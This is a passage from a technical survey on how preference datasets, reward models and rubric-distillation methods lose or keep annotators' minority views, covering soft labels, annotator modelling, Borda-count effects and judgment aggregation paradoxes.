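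Clustering, which keeps one randomly chosen principle per group, can cause a different loss, in which neither the minority's view nor the majority's reaches the final list. "Prefer the answer that gives a recommendation" and "prefer the answer that avoids giving a recommendation" share a subject and most of their words, so they may well end up in the same group. Suppose each of the 14 contested pairs has contributed one principle and all 14 are in one group. The program will pick the minority's version 30% of the time. That version will then almost always fail the test against the labels, and since the majority's version is already gone, the list will contain nothing about recommendations. Findeis and colleagues warn that good principles may never be tested if there are too few groups.

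Henneking and Beger replace the random pick with the principle closest to the centre of its group. This keeps out oddities like the hot sauce rule. But in a group that mixes both sides, the centre would lie near the majority's nine or ten principles, so the minority's version would rarely be chosen. A second version of their method groups similar preference pairs first and writes principles from three pairs at a time, chosen so that most of the three reflect the same rule. A single dissenting pair can then be outvoted before any principle is written. On UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, filtered to pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, the second version raised accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2%. On Anthropic's human-labelled harmlessness data, which was not filtered in this way, accuracy rose only from 60.65% to 60.75%.

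Auto-Rubric, the method of Xie and colleagues, gives the minority a better chance at this stage because it chooses its final set of criteria for variety rather than agreement with the labels. Both sides' criteria can survive if they are worded differently enough.

Xie and colleagues observe that the raw pool of criteria usually contains conflicts, and that giving a judge the whole pool makes its reasoning unstable. They address this by removing redundant criteria. However, two opposed criteria are not redundant, so the judge still has to choose between them for each pair it compares, probably using its own default preference.

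### Why labels alone cannot teach an exception

A single principle could in theory serve both groups if it included a condition, such as "prefer the answer that sets out several positions, unless the user asks for a recommendation". Whether a program can learn such a principle depends on how the two kinds of label differ.

If annotators had preferred recommendations only when the user asked for one, the difference would be visible in the prompts, and ICAI+, a refinement of the method by Clifford and colleagues, might detect it. ICAI+ tests each principle on a small sample, discards the weakest and has a language model rewrite the borderline ones using cases where they succeeded and failed. The rewrite could add the condition that the user asked for a recommendation. But a principle that is right 30% of the time would be discarded before the rewrite if the accuracy floor were above 30%.

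In the 70-pair example, a condition based on the prompt would not help, because annotators disagree about the same prompts. The condition would have to depend on the person, so that people who want advice get a recommendation and people who want to weigh the positions get them set out. This principle would be right on all 14 contested pairs if the program had a record of who labelled each one, but most preference datasets provide only anonymous labels.

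Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how little an anonymous label reveals. They describe the responses to a question with three quantities. The first, $\mu$, is the average direction of preference, from −1 to +1. The second, $\tau$, measures persistent disagreement: it is the variance between annotators in what each tends to choose. The third, $\alpha$, is the share of responses that would have been a tie, a refusal or "can't compare" if the form had allowed it. When the form forces a choice, they assume that these people pick at random. The probability of choosing the first answer is then $(1+\mu)/2$, which depends on $\mu$ alone. The other two can take any values within these limits:

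$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

A 70% to 30% split means that $\mu$ is 0.4. At least three different populations would produce it:

- 70% of people always want several positions and 30% always want a recommendation ($\tau = 0.84$, $\alpha = 0$).
- Everyone is alike, and each person picks the several positions seven times out of ten ($\tau = 0$, $\alpha = 0$).
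- 40% of people always want several positions, and the other 60% have no preference and pick at random ($\tau = 0.24$, $\alpha = 0.6$).

Only the first population contains a minority view. In the second, it makes sense to average the labels and ignore the variation. In the third, the developer should find out why most people don't care. The developer can't tell which population they are dealing with from anonymous labels, however many they collect. Saravanan and colleagues prove that when two populations look the same in such labels, any test based on the labels alone must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

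Asking the same person the same question twice would help. In all three populations, two different people disagree 42% of the time, but people contradict their own earlier answer 0% of the time in the first population, 42% in the second and 30% in the third. The rate of disagreement between people minus the rate of self-contradiction always equals $\tau/2$. Letting people decline to choose reveals $\alpha$ as well. Simulations confirmed this, but they used 512 anonymous labels per question and between 2 and 64 repeats, far more than a dataset with one label per pair provides.

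Even repeated labels don't show whether the people who want advice about streets also want it about medicine, and a principle about types of reader depends on that. Finding out requires a record of who labelled what across many pairs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly shows that, without information about annotators, no method that minimises an average error over the data can reliably estimate how much people vary in the strength of their preference, however much data it has.

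A toy example in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) is a partial exception. In it, a model recovers the separate preferences of two annotators from labels that don't identify them, because the researchers correctly specified in advance how the two annotators make their choices. A developer with 70 anonymous pairs doesn't know how the annotators chose, and can't use the labels to confirm a guess.

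### How many labels it takes to represent a population

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) offers a theory of the sampling effect. It studies collective decisions in which there are too many people and questions to ask everyone everything, as with a jury or a preference dataset. The data are random pairs of a person and a question, as in the 70-pair example. A procedure uses this sample to choose a complete set of answers, one for every question, from a limited number of possible sets. For a judge, each possible set contains the verdicts that some permitted list of principles would produce.

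Qiu scores an output by the average share of people who agree with its answers, and asks how large a sample must be for the score on the sample to be close to the score in the whole population. For questions with two options, it is enough to have

$$|S| \ge \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\, V \left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of labels, $\epsilon$ is the error allowed and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. $V$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of possible outputs is. It is the largest number of questions that the outputs can answer in every possible combination. The constant $c$ is unspecified, so the formula gives no definite number of labels, but it does show that halving the error takes at least four times as many labels.

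This result partly supports the case for short guidance. A few sentences can produce fewer patterns of verdicts than the weights of a large reward model, so $V$ is smaller and fewer labels are needed. Seventy labels is still a small sample. If a list fixed in advance agrees with 70% of them, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. Choosing the best of many lists on the same sample adds further error. Xie and colleagues stopped at 70 pairs because new criteria had begun to resemble the old ones, but similar wording doesn't show that the annotators represented anyone else.

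Qiu also proves that, with enough labels, majority vote comes within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible score. Majority vote here means choosing the output that agrees with the most labels in the sample, which is also the stated goal of Inverse Constitutional AI. In the 70-pair example, the best possible score is 94%, and reaching it requires overruling the minority on all 14 contested pairs. Always siding with the minority on those pairs would score 86%. A sample large enough to represent the population in this sense is also large enough to reliably identify the majority on every question.

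The fairness conditions that majority vote meets in Qiu's framework don't protect the minority either. The first rules out an answer that everyone opposes if it can be reversed without changing anything else. The second protects the majority from a minority, since under it no group smaller than half the population can dictate the result on a question whichever side it takes. Neither condition requires that 30% of the people get their way on any of the questions they care about. When questions have three or more options, Qiu proves that no procedure can meet all of a small set of reasonable conditions for every population. This extends Arrow's theorem, a classic result about voting, to decisions based on samples. The result doesn't apply to choices between two answers, so the minority in the 70-pair example loses because of the chosen goal, not because a fairer result is mathematically impossible.

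### Disagreement removed before distillation

These steps apply only to contested pairs that reach the program, and some widely used datasets filter many of them out beforehand. The chip company NVIDIA describes this filtering in detail in the papers on its HelpSteer series of datasets.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer. If the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more people rated the answer. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed the roughly 10% of samples where even those differed by more than two points. The vendor also removed ratings from annotators who consistently disagreed with others, as anyone with a steady minority view would. Together, these steps removed about half of the ratings. The researchers acknowledge that differences can come from individual preference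 as well as misunderstanding, and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

The same project also asked annotators to compare the two answers directly, on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers left out a tie option to discourage noncommittal answers. In Saravanan and colleagues' terms, omitting ties hides $\alpha$. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) again kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where these were more than two points apart. In the paper's example, a pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3 was dropped because the closest three scores, −1, 2 and 3, are four points apart. The team also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average score rounded to zero, such as a pair scored −1, −1 and 1.

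The team therefore handles a contested pair in one of three ways. If the annotators disagree mildly, their average score rounds to zero and the team excludes the pair. If they disagree strongly and no three scores are close together, the team also drops the pair. But if five annotators give scores of −2, −2, 2, 2 and 2, the team keeps only the three 2s, so the dataset records a three-to-two split as unanimous.

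These filters greatly increased the measured agreement. The team used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw comparisons to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the near-zero pairs were removed. Filtering made sense for NVIDIA's researchers, who wanted reward models that could tell good answers from bad ones. A model trained on only about 10,000 pairs of HelpSteer2 answers topped the main leaderboard for reward models in June 2024.

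In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same limit to a larger and more diverse dataset, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. They explain that a wide spread among the closest three scores suggests the task was "overly subjective" or annotators had missed something important. They released the pairs that averaged zero but did not train reward models on them.

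Xie and colleagues took their 70 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3 after NVIDIA had removed the pairs with the widest disagreement and the outlying scores on the rest. They found that a few dozen pairs contain nearly everything there is to learn, but in this data the annotators appear to agree much more than they really did.

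## Keeping the spread of judgments with soft labels and annotator models

NVIDIA's researchers treated a wide spread of scores as a sign of a problem with the task. Other researchers think models should learn the spread. In *Position* (2025), Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank call this spread human label variation. They say language researchers first discarded it as noise and later used it as a signal that could improve a model. They want it preserved as an end in itself, because it reflects real differences in what people value, though they still count misclicks and misread instructions as errors. They mainly ask dataset builders to publish every annotator's label, as NVIDIA has since done for HelpSteer2.

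### What a soft label teaches

With every label available, the simplest thing a developer can do is train on the shares. Take the pair about car-free streets, where 70% of annotators prefer the answer that sets out several positions. Let $d$ be that answer's score minus the score of the recommendation, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that someone picks it. The loss for the soft label and its slope are

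$$L = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = p - 0.7$$

Training widens the gap while $p$ is below 0.7, narrows it while $p$ is above 0.7, and settles at $p = 0.7$, where $d = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. A hard label replaces 0.7 with 1, so the slope becomes $p - 1$, which is negative at every finite gap. Training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it, such as a limit on the weights. At a gap of 5, the hard-label loss has fallen to 0.007, while the soft-label loss has risen from its minimum of 0.61 to 1.51.

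The developer can treat each of the ten labels as a separate training example instead of calculating shares. Seven examples contribute $-\log p$ and three contribute $-\log(1-p)$, so the average loss is the same.

But a correct gap does little to preserve the minority's preference once the developer uses the scores to train another model. If that model only maximises its score, it will set out several positions every time, whether the lead is 0.85 or 8.5. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The best trade-off between score and penalty is to give each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score. If both answers were equally likely at the start, $\beta = 1$ reproduces the 70% to 30% split exactly, but $\beta = 0.1$ gives the majority's answer 99.98% of the time. A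 judge that has to name a winner also loses the spread.

A developer who wants a model to give the minority's answer three times in ten has to train it directly towards that distribution. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried this. An earlier method combined the outputs of several models, each representing a community, and weighted them by, for example, the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. The 2026 paper instead uses data on how people's values are distributed on every question, which typical preference datasets lack.

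### Modelling annotators one at a time

Hate speech researchers ran into this problem before chatbots were common. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out that majority labels can contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. If different people label two posts that contain the same phrase, one may be marked as hateful and the other not.

Their model predicts each annotator's label separately. BERT, an early language model, turns each post into a list of numbers, and an output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label from those numbers. All the annotators' labels train BERT, while each output layer learns only from the posts its annotator labelled. If the developer needs a single verdict, a vote among the predicted labels decides it.

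On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, this model matched the majority label better than a model trained on majority labels. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts it flags, was 59.5, against 57.3. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the majority-label model. The variance among its predicted labels tracked annotators' actual disagreement more closely than standard measures of model uncertainty, so a moderator could use it to decide which posts need a human reviewer.

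The Gab data had only 18 annotators, who labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. A second dataset, of emotions in Reddit comments, had 82 annotators, 29 of whom supplied fewer than 1,000 training labels. On that dataset, the method beat majority-label training on only two of six emotions. When Davani and colleagues restricted the data to the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped. With 70 preference pairs in total, an output layer for each person would have almost no data to train on.

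Giving the model a description of each annotator can help with this. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) used data in which each person had rated only 20 texts for offensiveness, from 0 to 4. The model received each text with a short description of the rater's demographics and answers to a survey about their online experiences. The average error in predicting an individual's rating fell from 0.88 to 0.69, and the error in predicting the variance among raters fell from 1.16 to 0.78. Survey answers alone helped about as much as demographics alone, so a developer may not need to ask about race or sexual orientation.

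A second part of the system predicts which group a text targets, and the system then estimates how members of that group would rate it. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of the targeted group bear the harm and usually know most about it, so a developer should know when they disagree with the majority. A group that makes up a small share of the annotators can then influence decisions about statements aimed at it. The relevant group is harder to identify for street policy, since drivers, cyclists and people with limited mobility could all claim to be the most affected.

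Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts individual annotators' judgments and lets the user decide whose count. The user chooses the demographic make-up of a jury, and the system returns the jurors' predicted judgments and an overall verdict. Fleisig and colleagues object that users may not recognise which group a text targets, and that the users' own backgrounds may affect whom they choose. But the choice is at least visible, whereas with a majority vote, whoever recruited the annotators makes it.

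As reward models and language-model judges replaced these small classifiers, some researchers built a separate reward model for each group, and others gave each score its own spread.

### Pooled training as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single reward model learns when annotators want different things. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

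They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. The proof assumes unlimited data, scores that can take any value, and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs. The Borda count of an answer $a$ is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favour $a$ over $b$, with an answer compared to itself counting as one half. With only two answers, the majority's choice wins. With more, it may not. Suppose there are four answers about car-free streets, and the two groups of annotators rank them as follows:

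| Answer | Rank for the 70% | Rank for the 30% | Borda count, all four answers | Borda count without the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several positions | 1 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Recommendation with reasons | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Recommendation without reasons | 3 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| The single word "Yes" | 4 | 3 | 0.20 | – |

With all four answers in the data, the reward model scores the reasoned recommendation highest, although 70% of people prefer the answer with several positions. If the one-word answer is removed, the majority's favourite scores highest instead. The outcome for a minority therefore depends partly on which other answers are in the comparisons, and few developers consider this when choosing which answers to compare.

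Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, if the majority pretended to like the reasoned recommendation least, its count would fall to 0.35 and the majority's favourite would win again. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, cite the Borda result as a case where developers commit to a voting rule through their training objective, even when they mean to stay neutral.

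Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from mostly high-income users. Those users prefer answers that don't discuss the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users gain one unit of benefit from the change and 20% lose ten. Average benefit falls by 1.2 units, but the comparisons show only that 80% prefer the new version. If people had rated the benefit of each answer, ordinary regression on those ratings would have recovered the average.

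Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested it on data from Anthropic in which some annotators had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labelling which standard each comparison used. The method detected that the data mixed two standards. When the researchers penalised answers with uncertain scores, the reward model became much less likely to favour answers that complied with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The same penalty could help a minority by favouring answers that nobody strongly dislikes, but it might also favour bland ones.

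The method can have trouble telling a wide spread from a narrow one. In a common version, each score follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference in means of 0.52 with a combined spread of 1 gives a 70% share, and so does a difference of 5.2 with a spread of 10. Distinguishing the two requires other comparisons or information about how strongly people felt.

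### Reward models that stay decisive

Zhang and colleagues counted the contested pairs in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref and read samples of them to find out why people had disagreed. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
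| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. When the question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preference. Three researchers labelled the causes separately and agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6), so the percentages are rough.

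They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models in two ways, on majority labels and on every annotator's label as a separate example. The derivation above shows that the second is equivalent to training on soft labels. Score gaps should be small for pairs that annotators disagree on and large for pairs they agree on, so a small gap should be a useful warning of disagreement.

None of the models did better than guessing at telling contested pairs from agreed ones. The researchers measured how often a model ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. On unseen pairs, the models trained on every label scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, while those trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and 0.482. Two large published reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref.

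Training on every label made the model less confident even on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed. On those pairs, the average probability it gave to its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The model still didn't learn which pairs divide annotators.

The derivation describes a single pair whose scores can vary freely, but on a new pair the model has to predict the vote from the text. It may fail because the features that divide people are often the most obvious ones. If a model has learned to favor detail in general, it could give very different scores to a long answer and a short one, even though many readers want brevity. A small gap between scores can also mean indifference rather than disagreement.

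Zhang and colleagues did better by predicting a spread directly. Their model gives each answer a mean and a variance, and learns from whether each annotator chose a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 at spotting contested pairs, which is still weak, but it predicted individual choices as accurately as the ordinary reward models did. The earlier version of distributional preference learning, which doesn't use ties or preference strength, scored 0.549 and 0.573 on the same datasets and was much less accurate at predicting choices.

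Language-model judges were just as decisive. With the standard Arena-Hard prompt, a judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed and 76.0% of those where they had strong, opposing preferences. When annotators split over whether a model should comply with a request, the judge favoured the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.94.

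The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks so that developers don't lose points for following a consistent policy, such as asking for clarification. This is fair to developers, but a benchmark without those prompts can't show how a judge treats people in the minority.

### Does keeping disagreement improve training?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of handling disagreement between raters in training. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, each on a five-point scale. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they differed by at least one point on 85% of the answers. The researchers trained seven models of up to 14 billion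 parameters on five versions of the toxicity ratings, then used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average of each answer's ratings, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting, and conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. The comparison is flawed because the versions of the dataset differ in size. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings, about three times as many as keeping one per answer. Requiring full agreement keeps only about one answer in seven, which alone might explain that version's poor result.

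Averaging makes a better comparison with majority voting, since both leave one rating per answer. It did much better than majority voting, but it doesn't preserve disagreement. Ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, the same as two ratings of 3. Averaging does preserve small differences in degree, so the benefit may come more from finer ratings than from dissent. This is consistent with another result in the study, where reducing the five-point scale to two options while keeping every rater weakened the effect from −0.242 to −0.198.

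Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented dissenting raters better. In the study, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. That gap is smaller than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority, so the rule for merging ratings can affect a model more than the choice of raters, even though it looks like a technical detail.

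### Three annotators are not enough to measure a split

A soft label is only as good as the number of people behind it. If 30% of the population holds a view and three annotators label a pair, the standard error of the estimated share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{3}} = 0.26$$

or 26 percentage points. Three annotators can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. On 34% of contested pairs, all three will side with the majority, and the label will show no dissent. Getting the standard error down to 5 points takes 84 annotators per pair.

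A reward model can average over similar pairs, so it doesn't need an accurate share for each one. Forty-two labels from different people, spread over 14 contested pairs, estimate the overall share to within about 7 points. This works only if the model can identify that the 14 pairs raise the same issue, but the reward models Zhang and colleagues tested were bad at identifying contested pairs.

Language models could supply some of the missing information. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probabilities that a news sentence was factual, opinion or mixed, instead of a single label. They compared these probabilities with the votes of five people on each of 3,575 sentences. On a distance measure where 0 is a perfect match, the probabilities scored 0.130 to 0.162, and the models' single labels scored 0.259 to 0.303.

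That comparison favors the probabilities, because a single label can never match a divided vote. The probabilities were less reliable as a replacement for people. When Wang and Li used them without any human labels to estimate differences between groups of texts, the probabilities beat single labels in only five of nine tests. With a few hundred human judgments to correct them, the probabilities did better in all nine, and in one method the error fell by 3% to 21%. A developer with few annotators might use a model's probabilities as a first guess at the split, but would still need people to correct it.

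### Raters who would accept either answer

Collecting more labels won't help if the rating form doesn't let raters record what they think. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied cases where one person considers several ratings reasonable. The usual form makes that person choose one, so the researchers propose asking for a response set, meaning every rating the person would accept.

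Suppose ten people rate whether a comment is toxic. Four are sure it isn't, and six think either answer is reasonable. If the six have to pick one answer and all choose "no", the soft label records 0% for "yes", although 60% of the raters would have accepted it. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs the 60% figure. The researchers prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets, meaning all the answers each rater finds reasonable, unless the form tells people what to do when several options fit, for example by offering "maybe".

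This affects how developers choose a judge, because they normally pick the one that agrees most often with people's forced choices. But judges differ in how they choose when several ratings seem reasonable, so a judge can match people's forced choices and still disagree with them about which ratings are acceptable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In one toxicity test with eight judges, the usual method ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. When measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions to allow or remove comments were 30% less consistent with people's.

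The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate their response sets under a range of assumptions. The 31% is the worst case across those assumptions. Soft labels did help. The best measure based on forced choices compares the full shares of votes, and it stayed close to the response-set method until about 20% to 30% of the people who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes". The researchers recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or asking for response sets on about 100 items and using those to correct the rest.

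### From soft labels to written guidance

All these methods keep the spread of judgments in a model's weights or in the test used to evaluate a judge. The main methods for distilling guidance, including Inverse Constitutional AI and Auto-Rubric, learn from one preferred answer per pair, so they cannot take soft labels as input.

Feeding shares into the existing selection rule wouldn't help the minority. On the 14 contested pairs, a principle favouring recommendations would still score −5.6, and it would no longer occasionally be selected by chance.

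The guidance would have to state the split, and the score would have to reward a judge for getting it right. Xu and colleagues suggest courts as a model, since they issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions with it. A principle could read "prefer the answer that sets out several positions; about three readers in ten would rather have a recommendation". The judge would then report a probability of 70% along with its choice. Reconstruction accuracy doesn't depend on that number, but the log loss used to train reward models does. On contested pairs with this split, a judge that reports 70% has an average loss of 0.61, while one that reports 99% for the majority's answer has a loss of 1.39.

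A developer could therefore select principles by log loss and keep the sentence about the three readers in ten. That figure would still be imprecise, because with one label on each of the 14 contested pairs, its standard error is 12 percentage points.

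## What judgment aggregation theory says about combining criteria

A minority's principle can stay in the guidance and still never change a verdict, because the judge has to combine it with the other principles. Developers often leave that step to the judge model. Others see guidance as a collective decision, like a committee's policy, and think developers should state the rule that turns many opinions into one text and many criteria into one verdict. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that pooling labels from different people already combines their preferences, but in a way that is hard to see or defend. They want developers to choose the rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into joint decisions.

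Judgment aggregation is the branch of that theory closest to rubrics. It studies how groups answer several connected yes-or-no questions, like those a grader faces when deciding whether a response meets each criterion and whether it is acceptable overall. The problem first attracted attention in legal research on courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) then gave it a formal model in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* and proved that no rule for combining judgments can have every property a group might reasonably want.

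### Consistent annotators, inconsistent group

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) defines the field's basic terms. The agenda is the set of statements to be judged, along with their negations. A judgment set contains the statements one person accepts. It is complete if it contains each statement on the agenda or its negation, and consistent if all its statements can be true together. An aggregation rule takes everyone's judgment sets and returns one for the group. Majority voting on each statement is the most familiar example.

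Suppose three annotators judge an answer about car-free streets. They agree that an answer is acceptable if and only if it is both accurate and respectful.

| | Accurate? | Respectful? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator B | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the group affirms both criteria by two votes to one and then rejects the answer by two votes to one. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. It arises because A and B form the majority for accuracy while A and C form the majority for respect, so only A is in both majorities.

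List and Pettit also describe three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each worker thinks the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the sacrifice, yet every condition passes by two votes to one. In the same way, an answer could pass a rubric with three required criteria even though every annotator would reject it.

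This weakens the argument that people can hold readable guidance to account. An annotator who objects to a verdict will want to know which criterion the answer failed, but in the example it failed none. As List notes, Pettit has argued that people can contest and justify a group's decisions only if those decisions are consistent.

*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) shows that majority voting among an odd number of people is always consistent if and only if every link between statements can be broken down into requirements that involve at most two statements each. Any two majorities share at least one person, so the group can't violate such a requirement unless that person does too. Three majorities may have nobody in common, so the group can violate a requirement that involves three statements even if no individual does.

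The rules that an acceptable answer must be respectful and that it must be accurate do not create the dilemma, because each links only two statements. The dilemma appears only when the annotators add that accuracy and respect together are enough to make an answer acceptable, since that rule links three statements. A limit on the length of the guidance can have the same effect. If a list has room for two of three principles and each of three annotators votes for a different pair, every principle gets a majority of two votes and the list is too long.

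Replacing yes-or-no judgments with scores doesn't always help. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) points out that averages and medians can be inconsistent too. Suppose the three annotators score accuracy and respect as 0 or 1 and multiply the two to get an overall score. They average 0.67 on each criterion, which multiplies to 0.44, but their overall scores average 0.33. A weighted average of criteria, like the one in RubricHub, avoids this if everyone uses the same weights, because averaging the annotators' overall scores then gives the same result as applying the weights to their average score on each criterion. Adding a hard rule, such as a score of zero for any disrespectful answer, brings the problem back.

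### Why no rule meets all the conditions

List and Pettit's theorem covers far more than majority voting. It sets three conditions for an aggregation rule:

- **Universal domain:** the rule must work for every possible combination of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- **Anonymity:** the result must not depend on which person holds which judgment set.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a statement must depend only on people's judgments of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

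The group's own judgment set must also be complete, consistent and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted). The theorem is that no rule can meet all these demands if there are at least two people and the agenda contains two independent statements and their conjunction, as the small rubric above does.

The table also contains the proof for three people. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's judgment on a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. Two people accept "accurate", two accept "respectful" and two accept "not both", so the rule has to treat these statements alike. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires the group to accept "both accurate and respectful", which contradicts its rejection of "accurate".

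For larger odd-numbered groups, List and Pettit add pairs of people, one who accepts both criteria and one who rejects both, which keeps the three counts equal. In an even-numbered group, half can accept "both" while the other half accepts "not both", and the rule then has to treat a statement and its negation alike.

The proof doesn't rely on majority voting, so requiring two thirds or unanimity doesn't avoid the result. Dropping anonymity doesn't help much either. According to List, if extra support can never count against a statement, the only rules left for an agenda like this one are those in which one fixed person decides everything.

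Qiu's impossibility result, described earlier, doesn't apply to choices between two options, but this theorem applies even to linked yes-or-no questions. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, interprets such results as showing that groups have too many ways to decide rather than none. Different rules can give different answers, so somebody has to choose which rule to use.

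### What each escape gives up

Four common rules treat the three annotators differently:

| Rule | Result | Condition given up |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based: vote on the criteria and derive the verdict | Acceptable | Systematicity |
| Conclusion-based: vote only on the verdict | Not acceptable, with no judgment on the criteria | Completeness and systematicity |
| Distance-based: choose the consistent set closest to everyone's judgments | Three-way tie | Systematicity |
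| Quota: accept only statements with more than two thirds support | Nothing decided | Completeness |

A premise-based rule resembles ordinary rubric grading, in which the criteria determine the verdict. Its decisions always come with a reason, but here its verdict goes against two of the three annotators. Someone also has to decide which statements count as premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. An annotator might be more certain that an answer is unacceptable than of any particular fault in it, and work backwards to find one.

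Annotators can also manipulate this rule. Annotator C considers the answer respectful but inaccurate, and wants it rejected. If C falsely calls it disrespectful, the respect criterion fails by two votes to one and the answer is rejected. The only rules safe from this kind of manipulation are those that decide each statement from the votes on that statement alone and never count extra support against it.

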